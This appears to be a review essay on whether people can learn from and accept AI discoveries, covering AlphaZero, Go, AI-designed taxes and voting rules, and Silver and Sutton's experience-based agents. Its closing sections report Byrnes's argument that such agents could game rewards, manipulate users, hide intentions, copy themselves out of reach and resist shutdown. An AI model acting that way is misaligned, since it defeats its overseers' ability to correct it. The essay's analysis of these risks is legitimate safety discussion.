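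Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, solved puzzles without help. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions, without explanations, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from solving 13 out of 52 puzzles to solving 24 out of 51. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further up the board, provoking Black to push a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move had weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. One grandmaster called an idea from the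 same concept useful but "not natural".

Schut and colleagues reasonably call the study a proof of concept, since it had four participants and no comparison group that practised on unrelated puzzles. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the first may have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. Answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's, so the scores measure agreement with a stronger player, not whether the grandmasters would win more games.

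The lessons may have worked partly because AlphaZero and its pupils already shared many chess concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human concepts can be recovered from AlphaZero's network, although it never saw a human game. The overlap isn't complete. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) could identify ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers of another strong chess network, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers (*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*).

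### How AlphaGo changed human Go

In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played its famous move 37, which it estimated a human would choose one time in 10,000. A year later, its successor beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke as saying that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

People then began to learn from the machines. *Computers and chess masters* describes work by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of human moves was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program based on deep learning came out. Move quality rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off two points higher in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

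The timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused this, but a natural experiment in South Korea makes it likely. Go players serving in the army had no access to the new programs and didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

Human players now choose the same moves as AI much more often than before 2017, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. Some of this could be memorisation, since players can copy an opening without knowing why it works. But *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* cites a finding that openings became much more inventive between 2018 and 2021, and *Computers and chess masters* adds that more novel play was associated with better decisions. Players seem to have adopted new ideas as well as new sequences of moves.

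These players had strong reasons to study the programs, and years of practice had taught them what to look for, so an unfamiliar game is a harder test of whether a machine's discoveries mean anything to people.

### A strategy for a game that nobody knew

In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) tried this with 1,155 people. Players made ten moves through a network of 12 nodes, and each link they followed was worth between −50 and 400 points. They could see only the links leading from their current node. A player who always took the best immediate reward could earn up to 2,000 points, from ten gains of 200. But accepting three losses of 50 let players reach links worth 400 and earn up to 3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650 points.

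People avoid losses, so they rarely found the better strategy. A learning program found it in about five minutes of training. The researchers then set up 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. Half the groups were entirely human, and the rest included three trained programs in the first generation. From the second generation on, each person saw the scores of several earlier players and chose one to learn from, without knowing which were machines.

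Only one of the 600 people in the human groups discovered the better strategy. In the mixed groups, 90% of the first learners chose a program as their teacher. The strategy lasted to the end in 9 of the 15 mixed groups, long after the programs had gone, and died out in the other 6. About 30–50% of people in each generation of learners in these groups also described the strategy in writing. Every network they saw was different, so they hadn't just memorised a route.

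This is good evidence that people can learn a machine's discovery in a game they have never seen. But people designed this game, and they took care to make its best strategy learnable. In pilot versions, participants either found the strategy without the program's help or couldn't learn and pass on the long, exact sequence of moves it required. The strategy in the final version can be stated in one sentence: accept some early losses to reach the big rewards.

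A machine-designed game would have strategies like this only by luck, unless the design process tested for them. The same experiment suggests a possible way to do that. A designer could have a program master each new game, show its play to a few people, and keep the games in which those people improve. This would select for discoveries people can understand, but it would also discard games that take years to learn, such as Go.

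### Discoveries that nobody needs

People can use a discovery without understanding how a machine reached it. Brinkmann and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its predictions are useful even though it hasn't given scientists new intuitions about protein folding the way AlphaGo gave players new intuitions about Go. But as Hughes and colleagues point out, people can't properly oversee a system whose results they don't follow.

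A clear and correct result can also be worthless to everyone who reads it. Hughes and colleagues warn that in a field as broad as mathematics or biology, an open-ended system could produce "obscure theorems, useless proteins". Their definition can't prevent this on its own, because the observer decides what is interesting by choosing which features of an artefact count when measuring the prediction error. An observer who counts every detail could find an endless series of slightly harder sliding-tile puzzles both novel and learnable, and still have no reason to want them.

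Someone therefore has to decide what counts as interesting, and OMNI draws that judgment from human writing. Hughes and colleagues want systems that also bring unexpected and possibly important results to people's attention. This is harder because people can't list in advance what will surprise them.

A pointless game can still be useful for training if the skill learned from it carries over to something people care about. Nobody needs to win at GREMLIN's games, but the learning rule that came out of them helped new agents play Breakout and Space Invaders. AlphaGo's corner sequences, by contrast, are worth knowing only because people play Go.

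People may also come to care about a game after a machine has invented it. Nobody had any use for the trick of winning by filling a gap in a row of four until they could play Yavalath. But people who dislike Yavalath can choose not to play it, whereas they can't opt out of a tax that an AI has designed.

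## Do people accept rules that an AI has designed for them?

In economics, a *mechanism* is a set of rules for a group of people, such as a tax, an auction or a way of sharing money. *Mechanism design* is the search for rules that lead to a good result even when everyone acts in their own interest. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a sealed-bid auction. Suppose a buyer would pay up to £100 for a painting. If the highest bidder pays their own bid, the buyer has a reason to offer less than £100. If the highest bidder pays the *second*-highest bid, the buyer can do no better than offering exactly £100. Bidding more changes the result only if the buyer outbids a rival who offered over £100, and the buyer then pays more than the painting is worth to them. Bidding less risks losing the painting at a price the buyer would have accepted.

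Economists have proved which rules are best in simple cases, but they had only partly solved the problem of selling two items to two bidders when Tacchetti and colleagues wrote. A newer approach learns the rules at two levels. At the inner level, agents or people respond to the current rules, and at the outer level, a program changes the rules and checks whether the outcome improves. If both levels learn at the same speed, the program keeps fitting its rules to behaviour that has already changed. One remedy is to change the rules slowly while the agents adapt quickly.

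### The AI Economist

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Economist*, used two-level learning to design an income tax. Four or ten simulated workers move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses. Building a house earns a worker 10 to 30 coins, depending on skill. Every action requires labour, and each worker tries to maximise the benefit of its coins minus the burden of its labour.

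A program called the planner sets the tax rates at the start of each of ten tax years. It can't see the workers' skills. There are seven fixed income brackets, and the rate in each can be anything from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, which allows about 1.8 billion schedules. The workers get the revenue back in equal shares. In one version, the planner tries to maximise

social welfare = equality × productivity

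Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is 1 when everyone has the same amount and 0 when one worker has everything. If four workers have 10, 10, 10 and 70 coins, equality is 0.4 and welfare is 0.4 × 100 = 40. A tax might discourage work and cut the total to 80, but leave the workers with 15, 15, 15 and 35. Equality would rise to 0.75 and welfare to 60.

Training happens in stages:

1. The workers learn to earn money without taxes, while the researchers gradually raise the cost of labour.
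2. The researchers phase in taxes at nearly random rates, so that the workers learn to respond to many different schedules.
3. After about 30 million steps, the planner starts to favour rates that increase welfare. The workers and the planner then keep adapting to each other.

The early stages matter because an unskilled beginner facing high taxes could lose out by working and learn to do nothing.

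The academic benchmark was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates the best tax rates from the distribution of income and how strongly income responds to tax. In a simplified economy where each worker makes one decision, the planner learned almost the same tax rates as the formula gives. In the full economy, its rates scored higher than the formula's on equality times productivity, by 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten. An earlier version of the work reported a gain of 16%.

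The planner probably won because the formula assumes that one worker's response to a tax doesn't affect the others. In the simulation, a higher tax on the second-highest bracket led the best builder to buy less wood and stone. Prices fell, and the least skilled workers earned less even though their incomes were far below that bracket. The workers also learned to shift income between years so that more of it was taxed at low rates.

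The resulting tax schedule would be hard to defend in public. In the main four-worker economy, rates were highest on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and lowest just below and just above that range. Zheng and colleagues say such schedules have no intuitive explanation. Tacchetti and colleagues describe the rates as above 50% at every income and up to 80% on lower incomes, and doubt that voters would tolerate them. David Parkes co-wrote both that assessment and the AI Economist paper.

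The simulation leaves out most of what makes taxes contentious. Its workers always pursue their own interest, can't hide income and can't vote. The revenue doesn't fund schools or hospitals. The researchers roughly matched the distribution of income to that of the United States in 2018, but used little other real-world data. They say the results aren't ready for real policy. The earlier version also included a test with online volunteers, in which the AI's tax did about as well as the Saez formula. Tacchetti and colleagues call those results "somewhat equivocal".

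### A game about sharing money

The AI Economist's planner maximised a formula that researchers had chosen. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) instead trained a program to maximise votes.

Their experiment used an investment game for four people. In each of ten rounds, every player receives coins and decides how many to put into a shared fund, keeping the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the players. One player receives 10 coins per round, and the other three each receive 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the version.

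If the rule divides the fund equally, a player who contributes one coin gets 0.4 of a coin back, because the coin becomes 1.6 coins, which are split among four people. The group does best when everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping their coins. When people played under this rule, contributions fell over time.

Koster and colleagues compared three rules based on well-known political ideas. The *strict egalitarian* rule pays everyone the same. The *libertarian* rule pays each player 1.6 times their own contribution. The *liberal egalitarian* rule takes account of how much each player could afford:

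payout to player *i* = 1.6 × C × ρᵢ / P

Here C is the total contribution, ρᵢ is the fraction of player *i*'s coins that they contributed, and P is the sum of the four players' fractions. Suppose the richer player contributes 5 of 10 coins, and the three poorer players each contribute all 4 of theirs. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2.

| Rule | Payout to the richer player | Payout to each poorer player |
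|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richer player puts in 5 coins and gets 3.9 back. In the experiments, poorer players quickly learned to contribute under this rule, but the richer player's contributions stayed flat, which left less money to share.

### Training a program to win votes

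Training with live players would have been too slow and expensive, so the researchers built simulated ones:

1. **Imitate the players.** A neural network learned from about 4,000 records of earlier games to predict how many coins a person would contribute next.
2. **Imitate the voters.** In those games, the best predictor of a person's vote was their payout relative to the coins they had received. A simulated player therefore prefers rule A to rule B with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4(a − b))), where *a* and *b* are the player's relative payouts under each rule, added up over ten rounds. If rule A pays one round's worth of coins more than rule B, the probability is about 80%.
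3. **Train the designer.** Another network sees what each player received and contributed in the current round, and decides how to divide the fund. It learned to win simulated votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had beaten the other human-written rules in a simulated tournament. This took about 10 million simulated games.
4. **Test and repeat.** New groups of people played under the designer's rule and a rival. The researchers used the results to improve the simulated players and trained the designer again.

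The final rule pays players mainly according to the fraction of their coins they contribute, as the liberal egalitarian rule does. But anyone who contributes less than about half gets almost nothing back. The rule therefore favours players who start with less and punishes free riders. Both ideas are familiar, but political philosophers don't usually combine them this way.

The researchers then tested the rule on new players. Each group played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, in varying order, and then voted on which to play again for money.

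| Rival | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on purely self-interested simulated players | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | 62.4% |

The closest rival was the liberal egalitarian rule, which philosophers had already thought of, and the vote depended on how unequal the players were. The AI's rule won 64.5% of the vote when everyone started with the same amount. But *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), a preprint of the study, reports that it won only 43.5% in the most unequal games, where the poorer players received 2 coins. Across the two most unequal versions together, the AI's rule won 47.4%, which the researchers treat as no reliable difference between the two rules.

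The rule trained on self-interested players shows why the human data mattered. When players started unequal, it paid out mostly to the three poorer players, who had most of the votes. The richer player soon stopped contributing, which left even the poorer players worse off. When all the players started equal, this rule was about as popular as the one trained on human data.

The human referees were 61 former players who practised for up to an hour and earned £2 for each vote. They tended to pay poorer players too little for contributing a large part of what they had. The comparison was uneven, since the referees had only a few practice games and the AI had millions. But unlike the AI, the referees could take a player's past behaviour into account.

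### Did the players understand the rule?

Koster and colleagues deliberately gave the designer no memory, so its rule depends only on the current round. A single chart can therefore show how the rule divides the fund between richer and poorer players.

The players never saw that chart. They knew the two rules only as referees marked with different letters, and had to learn from experience how each one worked. Nobody told them that an AI had designed either rule.

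In a questionnaire afterwards, players called the AI's rule more transparent and predictable than the rule trained on self-interested players. They also called it more predictable than the strict egalitarian rule, which divides the fund by four. This is hard to believe, and some players may just have given higher ratings to the rule they liked. Whether players expected to do better themselves under a rule predicted their votes far more strongly than any other answer, including which rule they thought was fairer.

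Tacchetti and colleagues describe a later method, HCMD-zero, that also removes the need for people to choose rival rules for training. It begins with a random rule. People play two games under the same rule and vote for the one they prefer. Chance makes the games turn out differently, so the designer can use the votes to work out which way to adjust the rule. After about seven cycles, the resulting rule was more popular than strong human-written rules.

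### Voting on aims

A real tax code is too large for voters to try out every version. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, propose asking people what a policy should achieve and letting an AI search for the policy. They call the framework Social Environment Design. People vote on an objective, a program looks for rules that serve it, and people live under those rules for a while before voting again. In symbols, the program solves

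maximise w(φ, π), subject to D(φ₀, φ) ≤ δ

Here φ is the new policy, π is how people behave under it, and *w* is the objective. D measures how far the new policy is from a starting policy φ₀, and δ is the largest distance allowed.

The choice of objective can decide the policy. Suppose one policy gives three people incomes of 10, 10 and 40, and another gives them 15, 15 and 20. A vote to maximize total income selects the first policy (60 against 50), while a vote to maximize the lowest income selects the second (15 against 10).

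This form of voting requires less of the public but gives weaker consent. Someone who votes for equality hasn't agreed to an 80% tax on low incomes, even if that tax produces the most equality in a simulation. In Democratic AI, people voted on a rule after experiencing its consequences. Zhang and colleagues allow for repeated votes, which would let people change the aim if they disliked the result, but not reject a particular rule directly. Their framework can also include the policy-maker's preferences in the objective, so the vote alone doesn't necessarily determine it.

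Zhang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a game in which players pick apples, which never grow back in an area that has been picked bare. A program taxes the apples in three brackets, and the objective combines the total harvest with that of the player who has the fewest apples. They released the code without experimental results, so there is no evidence yet that the method produces policies people would accept.

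### Rules written by language models

The designer in Democratic AI produced a neural network that the researchers then had to interpret, but a language model can write rules that people can read. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026) describes Medi-Sim, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites hospital policies as short, readable programs in a restricted language of administrative controls. A simulation scores each policy, accounting for how healthcare providers would exploit it, and penalises policies that reduce safety or access to care. No patients or doctors have judged the policies.

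In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), people did judge the process. The paper compares three ways for AI to write policy from public input. In the first, AI representatives argue on people's behalf. In the second, the person debates with four AI agents that play people with different backgrounds. In the third, a single AI interviews the person and writes the policy alone.

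People changed their policy preferences after all three, and more after debating in person than after leaving the debate to representatives. They preferred representatives that argued more assertively for them. Their ratings also varied with their personal characteristics and experience of AI, so one procedure may not satisfy everyone. The experiment examined how people want rules to be written, not whether they would obey them.

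### Does winning a vote make a rule legitimate?

The votes in Democratic AI are better evidence than an opinion poll because people had tried both rules, had money at stake, and couldn't judge a rule by who or what had designed it. The AI's rule also beat strong alternatives, including rules that have shaped political argument for decades.

But people can prefer a rule without accepting its authority. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) defines legitimacy as a judgment, by the people subject to power, that its use is rightful. It argues that people can reject a system that works well if they can't see who wrote its rules, why the rules bind them or how to have a decision reviewed. The players in Democratic AI had none of this information, couldn't appeal and couldn't vote against both rules.

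Hiding the author made the vote a fair test of the rule, but it also kept the vote from showing whether people would accept a rule they knew an AI had written. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that players might have preferred the human referees if they had known which was which. They also say that their results don't support "AI government" and that elected people should decide which policies to adopt. A follow-up could tell half the players that an AI wrote the rule, explain the rule to half of each group, and give some players a right of appeal.

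Such an appeal would be easier under some rules than others. A player who contributed 20% of their coins and got nothing from the Democratic AI fund could learn that this was because the rule pays almost nothing to players who contribute less than half. They could then argue that half is too much to require. A worker under the AI Economist's tax could look up the rate but couldn't get a comparable reason for it.

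A majority vote also shows little about the people who lose. About a third of the votes went against the AI's rule even when it faced its least popular rival. Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether people accept decisions that go against them. An AI interviewer collected personal experiences related to policy questions, and an interactive display showed these alongside predicted support for each policy. In a randomised experiment with 181 people, everyone encountered decisions they disagreed with, but those who used the display saw the decisions as more legitimate and trusted them more. This suggests that explaining where a decision came from can increase trust in it even when the outcome stays the same. However, a persuasive display could also make people accept a bad rule.

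Voting can also let a majority exploit a minority. Koster and colleagues think this matters less in their game, because poorer people outnumber richer ones in the real world too. That argument wouldn't apply to a rule about religion or disability. They suggest adding protections for minorities to the designer's objective, much as laws protect them now, but someone would have to decide what to protect. Tacchetti and colleagues add that people might act strategically to influence a rule if they know it will be trained on their behaviour.

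On this evidence, an AI can find rules that many people like at least as much as the standard alternatives. No one has yet tested whether people would regard such rules as binding.

### The choices people kept

| System | Who chose the objective | Which rules were possible | Who had the final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Economist | researchers | any rates in seven fixed brackets, with revenue shared equally | nobody, since the tax stayed in a simulation |
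| Democratic AI | researchers, who chose to maximise votes | any division of the fund based on the current round | players, for a few more rounds |
| Social Environment Design | voters, possibly with the policy-maker | policies close enough to the starting one | not settled |
| Medi-Sim | researchers | programs in a restricted policy language | nobody, since the policies stayed in a simulation |

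These limits ruled out many new ideas. The AI Economist could choose an odd tax rate, but it couldn't tax houses instead of income or give more of the revenue to the poorest worker. Democratic AI's designer couldn't let the players talk to each other or expel a free rider. Such rules might have been popular, but they were inexpressible in the sense of the corridor example.

Withholding memory also kept the designer from treating a first offence differently from a tenth. This may have mattered little, since human referees with memory still did worse than the designer. But those referees had little training, so we can't tell from their results what an AI designer with memory could have found.

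In Social Environment Design, the limit on change directly restricts how novel a policy can be. Suppose δ allows a tax rate to move by five percentage points. If each round starts from the previous round's policy, the rate could rise from 20% to 50% in six rounds, and voters could change the objective along the way. If φ₀ is always the original policy, the rate can never go above 25%, even if every voter would prefer 50%.

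## Could the real world set the rules, and who would then choose the goals?

So far, either people or programs working within human limits have written the rules. An AI could instead learn from the real world, where nobody decides how a body responds to exercise or how a metal bends. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes agents that learn mainly by acting in the world and measuring what happens. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Their chapter reports no new experiments.

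### Judging an action before or after its consequences

The chapter mainly criticizes *human prejudgement*. Developers often train a language model by having an expert rate its answers, or pick the best of several, before anyone has acted on them. The reward then measures what the expert expects to work. If a strategy is better than the expert thinks, the model cannot learn this, so the expert's judgement limits what the model can discover.

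Professionals grading AlphaGo's moves one by one would probably have given move 37 a low grade because it was so unusual. But AlphaGo's reward depended on who won the game.

A *grounded reward* comes from the environment after the agent acts. If an AI invents a cake recipe, an expert who scores the recipe after only reading it is prejudging it, while someone who eats the cake and says whether it was tasty is giving a grounded reward. Both are human opinions, but only the second depends on how the cake turned out. Silver and Sutton also suggest heart rate as a reward for a health assistant, exam results for a language tutor and carbon dioxide levels for a climate project.

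They support this with examples from history. An agent that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the work of spirits, and one that learned 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past these ideas by testing them against the world, which an AI that only imitates human reasoning can't do.

The argument works for strategies that raters underestimate. But Silver and Sutton go too far when they later claim that agents trained on human judgements cannot go beyond existing human knowledge. People can often recognise a good idea that they would never have had, as when a mathematician checks a surprising proof. Human ratings therefore limit an agent to ideas that raters can recognise, including some that are new to them.

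Some of the chapter's grounded signals also depend on rules that people wrote. Exams and profits are human inventions, and someone has to program the proposed simulator for measuring the strength of new materials. The chapter's main example from mathematics is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a formal proof system. The proof system checks each step reliably, but people wrote it.

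### Turning "improve my fitness" into numbers

An agent that maximises one measurement is not much use as a general assistant. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a neural network that calculates the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. In this *bi-level optimisation*, the agent maximises the combined measurements at the lower level, while the system adjusts how they are combined at the upper level, based on how satisfied the user is.

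The chapter gives no formula, but a simple one shows what the network would have to decide:

reward = *a* × (fall in resting heart rate) + *b* × (extra sleep) + *c* × (extra steps)

Heart rate is in beats per minute, sleep in hours per night and steps in thousands per day. Suppose the agent is comparing two plans:

| Plan | Heart rate | Sleep | Steps | Reward if *a*, *b* and *c* are all 1 | Reward if *b* is 5 |
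|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard runs in the evening | −6 | −0.5 | +4 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| Walks and an earlier bedtime | −2 | +1 | +2 | 5 | 9 |

The user's body determines the three measurements but not their weights. With equal weights, the agent learns to recommend the runs, but if sleep counts five times as much, it recommends the walks. It also recommends the walks if all the weights are 1 but the programmer records sleep in minutes, because the walks then score 64 and the runs score −20.

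Feedback could correct a bad choice of weights. If a user complains of exhaustion after a week of running, the network could raise *b*. But someone has to decide how much one complaint should count, and whether the user's comfort should ever outweigh their heart rate. A user who dislikes exercise could gradually train the network to stop recommending it. A sore knee doesn't affect the reward unless a sensor detects it or the user mentions it.

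In Markov decision process terms, the real world supplies the transitions, which determine what follows from each action. People still choose the agent's sensors, the software and machines it can use, and the reward. Transitions are the hardest part of a realistic environment to write by hand, so taking them from the real world removes many human assumptions, but not those about what counts as success.

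### A built world or the big one

Silver and Sutton have since taken different approaches. Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. He aims to build a superintelligence that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* (2026). Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion.

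Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, says in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the planned system will have no pre-training, won't imitate people, and will learn from its own actions "in a world built to teach it". That sounds like a simulation, which someone or something has to write. Ineffable has not described its simulations, so outsiders can't tell how much of them people will write. In September 2026 the company confirmed to Kahn that it had hired six people as "cofounders", but declined to comment further.

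One of the six, Junhyuk Oh, led the work on DiscoRL and will run reinforcement learning at Ineffable. DiscoRL found its learning rule in games that people had designed, but Ineffable could instead have an AI write its worlds, as SPADE does. Kahn explains that in reinforcement learning the person training the model sets the reward, so even a model that learns without human examples can have a goal that a person chose.

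Using a simulated world is in some tension with Silver and Sutton's 2025 chapter. They wrote that agents trained in simulators had mastered closed problems with precise rewards, but had not progressed to the open-ended problems of the real world. Richer simulations may do better, though the novelty of AdA's abilities levelled off even in XLand2.

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab. They want to build a trillion-parameter system that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, according to Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026). Their reasoning starts from the *big world hypothesis* that in many decision problems, the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes this hypothesis from their 2024 paper. Javed argued in a 2023 talk that such an agent cannot represent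 the best policy, according to Amii's summary, *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023).

An agent with 10 bits of memory can be in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different states, while a world that takes 20 bits to describe can be in 1,048,576. On average, 1,024 different situations must share each state of the agent's memory, and if those situations call for different actions, the agent will sometimes choose the wrong one. It does best by remembering what matters in its current situation and forgetting the rest, so it has to keep learning.

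Javed and Sutton argue that faster computers don't necessarily close the gap, because the world also becomes more complex as computing power allows larger simulations. Other researchers had represented the gap by explicitly limiting the agent, but the choice of limit can be arbitrary. In *The World Is Bigger!* (2025), Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues instead treat the agent as a computation running inside its environment, which constrains the agent no matter how large it is.

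In August 2026, Sutton used this argument to criticise synthetic data, training material that a model or simulator generates. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data* (2026) reports that he called any simulation of the world "microscopic" and said that nobody can make synthetic data for other people's minds. He also pointed out that somebody has to decide what data to generate, which brings human judgement back in. Human judgement also enters through SPADE's list of skills and GREMLIN's reward formula.

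The evidence on synthetic text is mixed. The Next Web cites a 2024 *Nature* paper in which models trained repeatedly on their own output got worse. It also cites later work in which models did not get worse when researchers added synthetic data to human data instead of replacing the human data. Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on about 400 billion synthetic tokens, or fragments of words. Sutton's objection is weakest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and strongest for the subjects he names, other minds and the physical world.

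A simulator can also be useful without being complete. Pilots learn a great deal in flight simulators that leave out almost everything about the world. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* raises the more ambitious possibility that, if neural networks trained on enough data tend towards the same picture of reality, a learned simulator might converge on the process that produces reality. An agent could then go straight from the simulator to the world. Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, want to study Sutton's problem by building simulators in which a small agent faces a much bigger world.

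Learning in the real world is also slow. Disco57 needed about 34 billion steps, which would take more than 1,000 years at one action per second. Silver and Sutton see the time that real experiments take as a possible safety benefit, because a drug trial can't finish overnight however clever the AI is. But the delay also gives companies in a hurry a reason to go back to simulation.

### Byrnes's objection

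Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects that powerful AI will learn mainly from experience. But Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that the chapter offers no workable way to make such an AI do what people want. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An agent can often raise a measurement without doing what the measurement was for. A fitness agent could get more "steps" by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise. A Spanish tutor could bribe the examiner.
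2. The user's feedback is one more measurement. The agent could raise it by threatening or manipulating the user.
3. The upper level of the system only chooses among combinations of such measurements. If maximising any of them leads to dangerous behaviour, a cleverer way of choosing doesn't help.
4. At present, developers who see bad behaviour can switch the agent off, change the reward and try again. An agent that plans well enough will treat this as one more obstacle. It could hide what it intends, or copy itself to somewhere the developers can't reach.
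5. The method will therefore look increasingly successful until agents are capable enough to resist correction, and by then the failure may be irreversible.

This is specification gaming by an agent with far more ways to act than a boat in a video game. Byrnes adds a different problem, *goal misgeneralisation*. An agent receives its reward only after acting, so it chooses a plan using a learned estimate of how good the plan is, and that estimate can be wrong in new situations. People similarly refuse addictive drugs that their brains would reward. Refusing is sensible for the person, but if an AI agent avoided what its reward favours, the designer who chose that reward would have lost control of the agent's aims. The reward can correct a bad estimate afterwards, but that is too late if the plan was to rewrite the reward.

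Byrnes argues that most people have innate drives to care about others and fit in, and that language models pick up much of their behaviour from human writing. An agent that learned only from heart rates and exam results would have neither those drives nor that writing to learn from, which is a reason to expect it to be callous.

Silver and Sutton anticipated part of this. They discuss a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up the Earth's resources. In their system, signs of human concern would change the reward before that happened, much as people revise a target when they see someone gaming it. They admit that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment, and that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods. Silver also said on a DeepMind podcast that he didn't claim to have the answers.

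Sutton replied to Byrnes on X, and Byrnes answered there. The post also quotes a talk in which Sutton objected to treating AIs as a threat when they "don't even exist yet". Byrnes fairly responds that the chapter itself predicts how such AIs will behave.

A reader commenting on the post suggested that developers may have to solve reward gaming before they can build extremely capable AI, which would also solve the safety problem. Byrnes expects ordinary corrections to deal with flagrant lying and cheating. That would leave the cases where the agent plans well enough to avoid being caught.

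The paperclip reply answers the first step of the argument but not the fourth, since it assumes that human distress still affects the reward and that the agent hasn't interfered. The third step is weaker. Byrnes supports it with examples but doesn't prove that every combination of signals is dangerous, and he thinks a safe reward function probably exists, though nobody has found it. A follow-up, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), stresses that reward functions are written in code, not ordinary language. A reward network that reads the user's words might make this easier, but someone would still have to specify what the network learns from, and the agent could exploit the network's mistakes.

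How much the objection applies to a system depends on where its behaviour comes from. An agent built on a language model starts with a great deal of human behaviour. Ineffable's planned learner would start with none, so it is much closer to the kind of system Byrnes has in mind.

### A scoreboard within reach

AlphaZero had no move that changed how the program counted wins, and the models that practised on Python problems couldn't alter the Python interpreter, so neither could tamper with how it was rewarded. But a fitness agent acts in the same world as its tracker, its user and perhaps the computer that stores its reward, so it might be able to change its reward by influencing them.

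Sutton and Barto require that the goal stay outside the learner's direct control. This takes no effort in a board game, but in the real world people have to enforce it with passwords, permissions and limits on what the agent may do. Schaul's condition that feedback stay aligned with what the observer wants becomes partly a matter of security, because even an excellent formula for the feedback is no help if the agent can edit the numbers that go into it.

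One way to reduce the danger is to reward only short-term results. An agent rewarded only for the user's fitness over the next hour would gain little by spending months acquiring money and influence. Byrnes objects that this gives up long-term planning, which was one of the main attractions of learning from experience.

Another group at DeepMind has developed a compromise called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An overseer judges in advance whether an action looks like a good step towards the long-term goal, and the agent isn't rewarded for the action's later consequences. The agent can make useful long-term plans, but only if the overseer can see why they would help.

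MONA deliberately brings back human prejudgement. Silver and Sutton want agents to find effective strategies that no human would have approved, while MONA is designed to rule such strategies out because some of them will be ways of cheating. Byrnes regards the two as inseparable, and I can't see how Silver and Sutton could get the new strategies without the cheating, or how MONA could prevent the cheating without losing good strategies.

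### When the system also picks the tasks

The user of a fitness agent names the goal, but systems such as POET, OMNI-EPIC and SPADE also decide what to work on next. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, argue that such systems raise a distinct safety problem of whether people can control their creativity productively and predictably. People want these systems because they produce things nobody foresaw, so nobody can list in advance everything to forbid.

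POET's obstacle courses show how control can prevent progress. A simulated walker that shuffles on flat ground can learn to walk upright by practicing among stumps, but a supervisor who allowed only courses that obviously helped with flat ground would block that detour. In a simulation, the supervisor can allow every course. Allowing everything would be reckless for a system that designs drugs or looks for weaknesses in software, where a detour could do harm before it led anywhere useful.

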